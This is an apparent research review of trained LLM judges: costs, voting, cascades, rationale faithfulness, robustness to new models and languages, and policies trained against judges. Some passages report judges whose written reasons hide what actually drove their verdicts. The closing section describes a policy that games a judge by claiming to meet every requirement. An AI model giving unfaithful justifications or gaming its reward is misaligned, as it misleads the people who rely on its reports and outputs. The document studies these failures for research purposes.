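
| Judge | All problems | Hard problems | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 76.0% | 54.9% | – |
| JURIST, 1.7B | 84.7% | 73.8% | $0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.5% | 72.1% | $62.85 |
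| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% | 73.8% | $106.48 |
| Perfect choice | 87.0% | 75.4% | – |

JURIST matched Sonnet 4.6 on hard problems at 1/463 of the cost. A judge's choice affects the result only when some programs work and others fail, which was true of about 31 problems. The overall difference between JURIST and Sonnet is two problems. JURIST's 73.8% comes from a single run, and its ten-run average of 71.6% is slightly below Haiku's score.

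JURIST would still be cheaper if it were a little less accurate. Its cost assumes a GPU rented at $2 an hour and in constant use, while the Claude figures are the prices customers pay. Training took about 16 hours on two GPUs, or $64 at the same rate, which is less than the cost of one pass with Sonnet. The $64 excludes the cost of creating the training data and any failed experiments.

JURIST also beat larger judges that were not specialised in choosing programs. It scored an average of 58.0% on programs from four models, compared with 56.5% for the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge and 55.6% for a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM judge, which judged each problem only once. Random choice scored 53.0%. JURIST also wrote less, using about 1,200 tokens per judgement compared with about 4,000 for RM-R1.

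### Repeated votes instead of more parameters

A small judge can also judge the same pair several times and combine the results. Combining 32 judgements raised DeepSeek-GRM's RewardBench score from 86.0% to 88.5%. Liu and colleagues found this comparable with a single judgement from a 671-billion-parameter model they had also trained to judge.

Whether this saves anything depends on how the larger model works. Writing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use. For a judgement of 500 tokens, ignoring the cost of reading the prompt, the totals are:

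- One judgement by the 27-billion-parameter model takes 27 trillion operations.
- Thirty-two such judgements take 864 trillion.
- One judgement by a model that uses all of its 671 billion parameters for every token takes 671 trillion.
- One judgement by DeepSeek-V3, the actual 671-billion-parameter model, takes about 37 trillion, because it uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token.

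Voting therefore took about 23 times as much computation as the larger model. But it saves memory, since at one byte per parameter the smaller model needs 27 GB and the larger one 671 GB. It can also be quick, because the votes can run in parallel. Voting makes most sense for someone who cannot host the larger model.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few votes. Increasing the number of sampled judgements from one to eight added 2.7 points across all of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks, and increasing it from eight to 32 added only 0.4. The smaller model matched the larger one only on RewardBench, where voting helped most.

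Voting has limits because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes, and taking the majority makes those mistakes more certain. Suppose that a judge is right 85% of the time on each easy pair and 40% of the time on each hard pair, and that 80% of pairs are easy. Its accuracy with one vote is 76% (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.4). With a very large number of votes, the majority would be right on every easy pair and wrong on every hard one, for an accuracy of 80%. If the judge were instead right 76% of the time on each pair, 32 votes would raise its accuracy above 99%.

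The results in J1 are less favourable to voting. Taking the majority of 32 judgements raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's overall PPE score from 59.8% to 61.3%, while a single judgement from the 70-billion-parameter judge scored 69.6%. If the judgements are equally long, the 32 votes take 3.7 times as much computation as the larger judge's single judgement (32 × 8 against 70) and raise the score by less than a sixth as much.

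A judge can also use more computation by writing a longer rationale. Chen and colleagues trained and tested 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 judges with rationale limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and found that accuracy improved as the limit rose.

### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Voting uses the same effort on easy and hard pairs, while a cascade uses more only on pairs that seem to need it. The cascade accepts a cheap judge's verdict when that judge's confidence is high and sends the other pairs to an expensive judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. The paper takes the highest probability as JEV's confidence.

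JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgements, while GPT-6 at a low reasoning setting cost $12.18. Both scored 92.5% on RewardBench, but on JudgeBench JEV scored 78.6% and GPT-6 scored 93.1%. JEV did about as well as GPT-6 when the judge could tell the answer from the text, but much worse when the judge had to work through mathematics, code or logic.

JEV's confidence was a good indicator of when it needed help. Li and colleagues split 4,850 judgements of preference and factual accuracy by whether JEV's confidence was at least 0.9.

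| JEV's confidence | Judgements | JEV | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 3,744 | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Below 0.9 | 1,106 | 67.7% | 75.0% |

Accepting the first group and sending the second to GPT-6 would give an accuracy of 0.772 × 94.7 + 0.228 × 75.0, or 90.2%. GPT-6 alone would score 90.0% and JEV alone 88.5%. The cost of a cascade, as a share of the expensive judge's fee, is roughly

e + c/C

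where e is the share of cases passed on, c is the cheap judge's price and C the expensive one's. JEV is so cheap that c/C is below 1% even when it judges every pair in both orders, so the savings depend almost entirely on how many cases it can settle.

For the main test, Li and colleagues fixed the confidence threshold in advance and applied it to 1,610 new pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench. The cascade sent 31% of them to GPT-6, including 25% of the RewardBench pairs and 65% of the JudgeBench pairs. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. The fee was higher than the formula suggests, probably because harder pairs are longer or need more reasoning.

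The extra 0.9 points amount to about 14 pairs and depend on the benchmarks' labels. A person who could not see the labels or verdicts reviewed 29 RewardBench pairs on which the two judges disagreed, and sided with GPT-6 on 17 and JEV on 5. JEV therefore appears equal to GPT-6 partly because of errors in the labels, and the cascade may be slightly less accurate than GPT-6.

A cascade saves less on harder material. Li and colleagues ran a live test on 570 pairs from two new sources, where JEV trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, and set a threshold for each source using 100 labelled examples. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it sent 74% of pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the fee. A cascade also needs a second judge that makes different mistakes from the first. Li and colleagues describe an earlier study in which three low-priced models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident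 errors, and a cascade barely beat the best single judge.

The method fails when the small judge is confident but wrong. On RM-Bench, when JEV's confidence was 0.9 or more, its error rate was 1.5% if the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% if the worse answer was more elaborate. On 200 general answers that had no reference text to check against, JEV agreed with human labels 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. GPT-5.4 agreed with them 56.0% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.96, so passing those cases to it would have helped little.

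## Whether a judge's reasons support its verdicts

A judgement with the correct verdict can receive full reward even if it contains a false claim, misses the main difference between the two answers, or gives a reason that did not influence the verdict.

### How guesses earn reward

Suppose a judge reasons validly on 60% of comparisons, always reaching the labelled verdict, and guesses on the other 40%. Half of its guesses are right, so its accuracy is 80%. Out of every 80 rewarded judgements, 20 are lucky guesses, so a quarter of the rewarded judgements rest on no valid reasoning. If v is the share of comparisons on which the judge reasons validly, then

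accuracy = (1 + v) / 2

share of rewarded judgements that are guesses = (1 − v) / (1 + v)

With the same mixture of reasoning and guessing on mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, lucky guesses would make up less than 0.1% of the rewarded solutions.

When a judge guesses the right verdict, GRPO reinforces its invented reasons along with the verdict. In this example, the whole training signal comes from guesses, because every advantage is zero on comparisons that the judge always gets right. On the others, nearly every group of eight contains both right and wrong guesses, so the advantages are not zero. Over many pairs these updates partly cancel out, but the judge will learn to rely more on a superficial cue that agrees with the labels more than half the time.

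A real judge may reason well in one sample and guess in the next. Suppose that out of ten judgements of the same pair, six are correct through sound reasoning, two are correct guesses and two are wrong guesses. Each correct judgement then gets an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one gets −2. The four guesses average −0.75, so training favours sound reasoning overall, but the two correct guesses still get the same +0.5 as the sound judgements.

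In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how often judges give flawed reasons for correct verdicts. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare judges' critiques with those written by HelpSteer3's annotators. The critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. On 500 mathematics problems, by contrast, correct answers very rarely came with invalid solutions. The rates for judges may be somewhat overestimated, because a critique can count as flawed if it gives a valid reason that the annotators did not mention.

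### Accurate, convincing and faithful rationales

A rationale is accurate if its claims are true, as when a judge writes that Answer A in the council notice example has 19 words and Answer B has 12. It is convincing if it would persuade a reader. A false claim that Answer A has 25 words might convince a reader who doesn't count them. A rationale is faithful if it gives the reasons that determined the verdict. If a judge chose B because of position bias but justified the choice with correct word counts, its rationale might be accurate and convincing, but it would be unfaithful.

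Nobody can list everything that influences a judge, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, keep the texts X fixed and change an irrelevant cue C, such as a label saying which kind of system wrote each summary. If the cue has no influence, the verdict r satisfies

P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)

and the rationale should not change either. Passing this test rules out only the cues that the researchers tried.

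Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, also checked whether judges mention such cues. They labelled one answer as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. On 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story 71 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, but never mentioned the dates in its rationales. GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 16 points on the stories and 30 points on factual answers, and it never mentioned the dates either. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its rationales for factual answers but only 5% for stories, although its verdicts shifted by about 30 points on both. A date might be a fair reason to distrust an old factual answer, but a faithful rationale would then mention it. The study tested six untuned judges, so it does not show whether training would make them mention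 such cues more often.

In PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues collected rationales from 12 untuned judges and asked people to work out which answer each rationale favoured, without seeing the request or the answers. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, readers recovered the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the human label from only 2%. A rationale that clearly supports its verdict is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right. Rationales for correct and wrong verdicts differed more in content. By an automatic measure, those for wrong verdicts covered 21–23% of the annotators' reasoning, compared with 36–39% for correct ones. Each label came from one annotator, so some of the "wrong" verdicts may be reasonable disagreements.

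Asking for rationales also had mixed effects on the verdicts. Mean macro-F1 rose by 1.4 points when the judges assessed all five criteria in one call, but fell by 1.5 when they assessed each criterion separately. Much of the rise came from three weak judges that often failed to give a readable verdict. Their scores rose by 7.0 points on average and their share of readable verdicts rose by 10.9 points, while six of the other nine judges got worse.

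### What verdict-only training does to rationales

Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse while its accuracy holds steady or improves. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split annotators' explanations into separate points and measured the share of those points that also appeared in a judge's reasons.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
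|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| GRPO, reward for the verdict | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| GRPO, reward for the verdict and the reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

After training that rewarded only its verdicts, the judge praised one answer without comparing it to the other in 62% of its reasons, up from 18%. Checking an answer for specific errors takes effort and earns no extra reward, so the judge did less of it.

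The combined reward multiplies the score for the verdict by a score for how well the judge's reasons match the annotators' reasons, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons gets zero reward. With this reward, a 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% for verdict-only training. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the judge's verdicts stopped following from its reasons.

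*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge. On HelpSteer3, verdict-only reinforcement learning raised the judge's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with unsound rationales also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, however, that share fell slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%.

The supervised stage may also affect whether a judge's reasons are sound. Among the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 judges, the one that first learned from example judgements gave unsound rationales for 32.9% of its correct verdicts, compared with 50.7% for the one that started from a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's general reasoning. However, Gemini 3 Pro prepared the reference rationales and graded how well the judges' rationales matched them, which may favour judges that learned to write like a leading model.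 Gemini 3 Pro's own rate was 5.6%.

### Decision certificate supervision

Human explanations are expensive, and a rationale can be sound without resembling one. *Judging the Justification* therefore treats each rationale as a "decision certificate", an argument that must justify its verdict, and scores it from 0 to 1 on three qualities:

- Soundness: the claims are true and the conclusions follow from them.
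- Coverage: the rationale addresses the differences that matter. GPT-4o-mini lists these beforehand from the request and the two answers, without seeing any rationale.
- Decision support: the verified comparisons are enough to justify the verdict.

The rationale's quality is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a zero on any one of them makes the quality zero. When the sampled judgements include both right and wrong verdicts, decision certificate supervision uses the best and worst judgements as a preference pair for DPO. When all the verdicts are correct, it pairs the best rationale with the worst if their quality scores differ by more than 0.25.

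One such pair of answers concerns how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours, while Answer B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply and arrives at about five minutes. Two judgements favour A, but only one identifies B's error. The other describes B's five minutes as "factually correct" and favours A mostly for its presentation.

| Judgement | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Quality |
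|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the error | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Accepts the error | 0.232 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.488 |

A reward based only on the verdict would score the two judgements equally. So would one based only on decision support, since both rationales consistently support A.

About 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs yielded about 10,000 supervised examples and 8,000 preference pairs for training. About 3,000 of the preference pairs contrast two correct judgements. The baselines used the same source data but selected judgements only by their verdicts. On JudgeBench, a judge gets credit for a pair only if it gives the right verdict with the responses in both orders.

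| Starting model and benchmark | Verdict only | Decision certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RM-Bench | 63.3% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JudgeBench | 39.1% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, RM-Bench | 73.5% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | 48.3% | 52.0% |

The gains are consistent but modest, about 12 or 13 of the 350 pairs on JudgeBench. Some of the improvement may come from having more preference pairs than the baselines, which could not use groups in which every verdict was correct.

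Training also improved the judge's rationales. The share with conclusions that did not follow from their premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. In a more demanding test, the researchers edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the rationale changed with it. The Llama judge updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5% before training. This shows that the rationales respond to the evidence, but the researchers acknowledge that the test does not establish whether they reflect how the judge reached its verdict.

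The scoring is weakest at detecting missing issues. It detected only 67.4% of rationales with key issues removed, compared with 89.5% of those with fabricated evidence and 92.0% of those with a reversed verdict. In a separate check, GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of the important issues that human annotators had identified. GPT-4o found 30%, so a stronger model of that generation would not have solved the problem.

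### Learning from written explanations

When annotators have explained their choices, a judge can learn from the explanations directly. In position-selective self-distillation, Hong and colleagues use one model as both student and teacher. The student reads the request and the two answers and writes a judgement. The teacher reads the same material plus the annotator's one- or two-sentence explanation, then gives its own probabilities for each next token of the student's judgement. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

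(1/T) Σₜ KL(p(· | sₜ) ‖ p(· | sₜ, z))

where sₜ is everything the student has seen and written before token t, and z is the explanation. Hinted sampling also shows the model extra information, but here the student writes its judgement without seeing the hint. Each token also gets its own correction, unlike in GRPO.

The corrections are concentrated where the judge names its criteria. These positions made up 0.4% of the tokens in a sample of judgements but 11.1% of the loss. An annotator's explanation can concentrate the teacher's probability on one criterion or spread it over several. When an annotator wrote that an answer "correctly includes" something, the teacher gave "Correctness" a probability of 0.97, while the student spread its probability over several criteria. For one story request, the student gave "Originality" a probability of 0.83, but the annotator had stressed verifiable facts,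 and the teacher spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

Hong and colleagues suspected that the first kind of correction teaches the judge to memorise particular words. They measured the student's uncertainty minus the teacher's at every position, using entropy, and trained only on the 30% of positions where this difference was lowest. Keeping a random 30% did worse, so the choice of positions matters. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in three ways on HelpSteer3:

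| Training | Chat (RM-Bench) | Maths (RM-Bench) | Factuality (RewardBench 2) | Maths (RewardBench 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-GRPO, reward for the verdict | 74.1% | 95.6% | 71.8% | 87.4% |
| Self-distillation, all positions | 76.7% | 94.5% | 78.5% | 81.4% |
| Self-distillation, selected positions | 80.5% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 84.2% |

Training with explanations helped most on tasks where the judge had to decide which criteria mattered. On mathematics, where correctness is the obvious criterion, training on verdicts alone worked as well or better.

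Hong and colleagues also used each judge to select creative writing. Another model, GLM-4.5-Air, wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the judge chose one through a knockout tournament of seven comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the chosen responses with reference responses. The chosen responses won 63.2% of the time with the position-selective judge, 61.2% with the ordinary self-distillation judge and 55.6% with the DR-GRPO judge. The 7.6-point lead over DR-GRPO shows that the explanations improved the judge's choices, at least by Claude's standards. Ordinary self-distillation accounts for 5.6 points of that lead, and selecting positions adds the other 2. The test measures only which responses the judge picks, so it does not show that the judge's written reasons are accurate or faithful.

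### When accurate verdicts are enough

Training a policy against a judge uses only the judge's verdicts, so two judges that reach the same verdicts supply the same reward, even if one gives poor reasons. On this view, a reward signal needs only accurate verdicts. The success of scalar reward models on chatbot users' votes lends this view some support, as does the success of Fein and colleagues' story judges without written reasons.

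The argument holds when the judge compares answers like those developers used to measure its accuracy, or when correctness is easy to check. It fails when training the policy changes its answers. Suppose a judge always prefers the answer with a bulleted list, and this is right on 80% of test pairs. Once the policy has learned to put bullets in every answer, that preference no longer helps the judge choose between them.

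Lai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against each of two judges with similar accuracy on HelpSteer3. The 32-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* scored 74.7% and an untuned Qwen3-14B scored 74.1%, but the first gave unsound rationales for 59.0% of its correct verdicts and the second for 40.0%. The policy's reward rose steadily with both judges, but its performance on other tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with the *Reward Reasoning Model* judge.

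Across seven judges, verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 with the policy's later performance, while the share of verdicts that were both correct and soundly explained had a correlation of 0.95. The gap depends heavily on the judge that caused the collapse. Without that judge, the published scores give correlations of about 0.81 and 0.90. Verdict accuracy was therefore a good guide to performance for the other six judges, but it did not predict the collapse.

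Lai and colleagues provide a closer comparison, with two 8-billion-parameter judges whose accuracy differed by less than a point on all three benchmarks. Over eight tests, the policy averaged 57.6 when trained with the judge that learned from verdicts alone, 59.7 with the judge that was also rewarded for sound rationales, and 58.1 with the untuned Qwen3-8B. Verdict-only training had raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but it did not make the model a better source of reward.

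## How trained judges fare on new models, questions and fields

Developers train a judge on answers from the models available at the time, then use it on answers from later models. The questions also change, and sometimes the field or language does too. A test set from the same source as the training data is a poor guide to how accurate a judge will be after such changes.

### Three tests of shelf life

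Singh and colleagues measured how well judges keep with three tests:

- Future-proofing: how much accuracy a judge trained on older models' answers loses on newer models' answers.
- Backward compatibility: how a judge trained on newer models' answers does on older ones, compared with a judge trained on the older ones.
- Question generalisation: how much accuracy a judge loses on questions that were not in its training data, compared with new answers to questions that were.

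Write Acc_new(J_old) for the position-consistent accuracy, on newer models' answers, of a judge trained on older models' answers. Then

future-proofing = Acc_new(J_old) − Acc_old(J_old)

backward compatibility = Acc_old(J_new) − Acc_old(J_old)

gain from retraining = Acc_new(J_new) − Acc_new(J_old)

The main dataset, DeepScaleR, has 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. The "older" models, such as Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, solved 17–26% of them, and the "newer" ones, such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42–50%. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so judges could not use differences in style between models to guess the label. The labels came from answer keys, so the study tests whether judges recognise correct answers, not whether they match human preferences.

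Singh and colleagues used judgements written by GPT-4o to train each of three starting models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) in three ways: with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO, and both losses at once. Each training set had 70,000 examples and each test set had 2,500 pairs. The old and new sets covered the same questions. The table averages the published scores over the three starting models, and its first two rows are for judges trained on older answers.

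| Measure | Untuned | SFT | DPO | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on older models' answers | 35.1% | 46.5% | 54.8% | 62.2% |
| Accuracy on newer models' answers | 31.6% | 43.5% | 51.4% | 57.9% |
| Future-proofing | −3.5 | −3.0 | −3.4 | −4.3 |
| Gain from retraining | – | +1.1 | +5.2 | +5.8 |
| Backward compatibility | – | −2.3 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Question generalisation | −0.3 | −2.5 | −5.8 | −6.3 |

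Every trained judge did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. No training recipe consistently had the smallest drop. Mistral-24B had both the smallest drop, with SFT, and the largest, with the combined loss.

However, the untuned models lost about as much as the trained ones, which suggests that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. On newer answers, the judges trained with both losses still led the untuned models by 26 points.

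The gain from retraining is better evidence that old training data handicaps a judge, because it comes from comparing two judges on the same pairs. Retraining on newer answers added about five or six points with DPO or the combined loss, but only one with SFT, which could be chance with 2,500 pairs. Retraining did little harm on older answers, where the largest decline was 3.3 points, for an SFT judge, and some judges improved. A developer who retrains a judge can therefore usually stop using the old version.

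Judges trained with DPO had more trouble with new questions than with new models. The untuned models did about equally well on familiar and new questions, so the trained judges' lower scores on new questions must come from their training. They had probably memorised some of the solutions, which would let them recognise a correct final answer without following the reasoning. The largest model, Mistral-24B, had the biggest drop. When trained on newer answers with both training losses, it scored 81.3% on familiar questions and 71.1% on new ones.

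All these effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Judges lost 0.1–1.8 points there on newer answers and gained 1.3–4.4 points from retraining.

### Continual training

A developer can train an existing judge further on newer answers instead of retraining it from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this with the DPO judges, adding one pass through the newer data after the original three passes through the older data. They conclude that the advantage of full retraining largely disappears for two of the three models, but their published scores on new questions do not support this.

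| Starting model | Old judge | After continual training | Fully retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Continual training recovered nearly half of the gap for Llama and almost none for the other two. It did better on questions from the training set, recovering between a third and a half. The comparison is a little unfair to continual training, which used only about 1,000 updates on newer answers, while full retraining used 2,800. Results also depend on β, which controls how strongly DPO holds the judge to its starting point. With β at 0.1 instead of 1, the Mistral judge fell to 62.4%, below its score before the extra training.

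### Reinforcement learning

Singh and colleagues did not train any judges with online reinforcement learning, so their study cannot show whether such judges lose less accuracy on unfamiliar material. The best evidence comes from judges of images. Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained one 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with SFT and again with GRPO. Both versions learned from human labels to answer yes-or-no questions about a single image, such as whether it was safe or matched its description. Wu and colleagues then tested them on choosing between two images by the same criteria, a format that was not in either version's training. They scored the judges by macro-F1.

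| Training | Six familiar tasks | Match with text, two images | Safety, two images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| SFT | 79.9 | 55.8 | 49.4 |
| GRPO | 79.7 | 60.6 | 82.2 |

The SFT and GRPO judges tied on familiar tasks. In the new format, the SFT judge did worse than the untuned model, while the GRPO judge kept its gain on safety and roughly matched the untuned model on text. However, the GRPO judge wrote out its reasoning first, while the SFT judge had learned to give only the label. An SFT judge trained on written judgements might have done better.

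*RoboJudge* (2026), a paper on judges of robot videos, reports a smaller and less consistent benefit from adding reinforcement learning to SFT. On VideoPhy2, an outside benchmark, the judge's correlation with the reference ratings of physical plausibility was 0.18 before training, 0.30 after SFT and 0.35 after both stages. On Physion-Eval, another outside benchmark, the judge did slightly better with SFT alone. Its Youden's J, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, was 0.056 before training, 0.105 after SFT and 0.093 after both stages.

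### A shortcut in the labels

A judge can also fail on material that differs from its training data in just one detail. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied judges that read the log of an AI agent's run and name the step where it went wrong. This task differs from comparing two answers, but the judges learn from labels in a similar way.

The 311 logs came from ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game with tasks such as finding a book and putting it on a sofa. To create each error, the dataset's builders added an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then let the run continue. After that step, the logs recorded the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The faulty step was therefore the last one with written reasoning in 310 of the 311 logs, so anyone could find the error in those logs without reading the reasoning.

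Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small Qwen models to output the number of the faulty step, training each model twice, and tested them on tasks left out of training. They then left the error in place and filled the empty reasoning fields after it with plausible sentences about the task, written by DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Judge | Original logs | Logs with the reasoning continued |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 100.0%, 99.7% | 2.3%, 0.6% |
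| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 99.7%, 99.7% | 64.0%, 68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4.1, untuned | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, untuned | 57.2% | 48.2% |

The fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points, while the untuned 8-billion-parameter model lost 4.5. The fine-tuned judges had learned to rely on the absence of reasoning after the error. Adding a bland sentence to the steps before the error did no harm in the two runs where Xu and Gao tried it, but adding the same sentence after the error lowered the four judges' scores by 1 to 59 points. At most 8% of their original answers moved to the new last step, so they were not simply picking the last step with reasoning. Most of the smaller model's wrong answers named the step before it.

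The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge was still more accurate than the untuned models on the altered logs, so it had learned something besides this shortcut. It may have learned a second shortcut, because a simple classifier that used the words of each step in isolation also found every error in the original logs.

Two common checks missed the problem. The judges scored almost perfectly on held-out tasks, because the logs for those tasks came from the same process and had the same gap. Rewording the faulty step made no difference, because the judges did not depend on its wording.

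Results on planted errors can be misleading in other datasets too. On AFTraj, which mixes planted errors with natural ones made by agents, a trained word classifier and an untuned GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3%. The classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Some of this difference may be due to subject matter, since all the coding errors were planted. Even so, pairwise judges such as J1 that were trained on deliberately damaged answers need testing on natural errors.

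### Changes of language

Most of the judges covered so far learned mainly from English. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges in 15 languages, using 11,478 exam questions with professional translations. Each pair they judged consisted of the correct option and a wrong one. Two of the judges, Prometheus 2 and the multilingual M-Prometheus, had been fine-tuned to judge.

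When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less so in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The gap was wider in social sciences and humanities than in mathematics and engineering. The judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, so the amount of text available for training does not fully explain the gap.

Zhou and colleagues also paired an English answer with one in another language and told the judges to ignore the language. They measured the preference for English as

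accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the other answer is correct

If a judge is right 85% of the time when the better answer is in English and 65% when it is in the other language, its preference for English is 20 points, even though its average accuracy is a respectable 75%. Most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, the results varied. Aya Expanse, an untuned multilingual model, nearly always favoured English, while M-Prometheus nearly always favoured the language of the question. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Prometheus judges were less prepared for mixed-language pairs because they were trained only on pairs with both answers in the same language.

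One explanation for language bias is that judges favour text that is more predictable to them. Zhou and colleagues tested this using perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. For M-Prometheus, the correlation between preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9–16% of the variation. The answer's language explained more of the remaining variation for Yoruba than for Chinese. Perplexity may account for somewhat more than this estimate, because GPT-4.1 had to rewrite the answers before perplexity was measured, which could have added noise.

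The study did not test the judges before and after fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether training caused or reduced the bias. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) offers some evidence that training carries over between languages. Judges trained in English, Spanish or Basque did best in their own language, but they also beat untuned models in the other two. Training on all three languages raised the correlation with reference scores by 4.2 points in Basque and 1.4 in Spanish, but lowered it by 4.7 in English. *mR3* (2025) extended training to 72 languages, and its judges outperformed the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on multilingual benchmarks.

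### What to check before relying on a judge

The most useful check is to collect fresh labels on current outputs, from the people whose preferences the judge is supposed to match. The questions should be new to the judge as well as the answers. The margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n pairs is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a judge that is right 80% of the time, the 95% margin of error is 7.8 points with 100 pairs and 3.9 with 400. A few dozen pairs are therefore too few to detect losses as large as those in the shelf-life study. Running the untuned starting model on the same pairs helps explain a drop in accuracy. If only the trained judge has become less accurate, its training data is the likely cause. If both have, the new pairs may be harder, although retraining may still help, as it did for Singh and colleagues. A judge that supplies the reward for training another model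 needs fresh labels during that training, because the other model's answers keep changing.

Evaluators should show the judge each pair in both orders, even if the judge passed this test on older material. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports position bias in most of the specialised judges it tested. Evaluators should report average accuracy separately from the share of verdicts that change with the order. Position-consistent accuracy combines the two, so Singh and colleagues' results do not show whether the judges had become worse at finding the right answer or only less consistent.

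A third check is to change the wording or presentation of the answers without changing which one is better. The judge in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* kept its advantage on reworded critiques, but Xu and Gao's results show that the change has to suit the way the labels were made. If someone made the labels by planting errors, the tester should look for traces of the planting. A quick way to do this is to train a simple classifier on partial information, such as length, formatting or one answer without the other. If the classifier predicts the labels nearly as well as the judge does, the judge's high score is weak evidence that it judges carefully.

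Finally, developers can train the judge without one field, test it on that field, and repeat this for each field. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) did this with a system that selects a jury of judges for each case. In one task, the system beat individual judges and fixed juries on all three held-out sources. In another, it generalized well to three sources but less well to SummEval, a set of summaries, so a system that does well in one unfamiliar field may do less well in another. People who did not train the judge can instead test it on a field that its published training data does not cover.

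## What happens when another model is trained against the judge

An error that hardly affects a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set can ruin a policy trained against that judge, because the policy learns to produce more of whatever the judge overrates. Suppose one test answer in 200 ends by claiming to meet every requirement, and the judge always scores the answer as if the claim were true. This error lowers the judge's accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Once a policy has learned to add the claim to every answer, the judge is wrong about every bad answer the policy gives.

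Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, derive an approximate rule for whether a training step helps. If A is the advantage that the judge's rewards give an answer, and R is the answer's true quality, one step changes the policy's average quality by about

η × mean(A × R)

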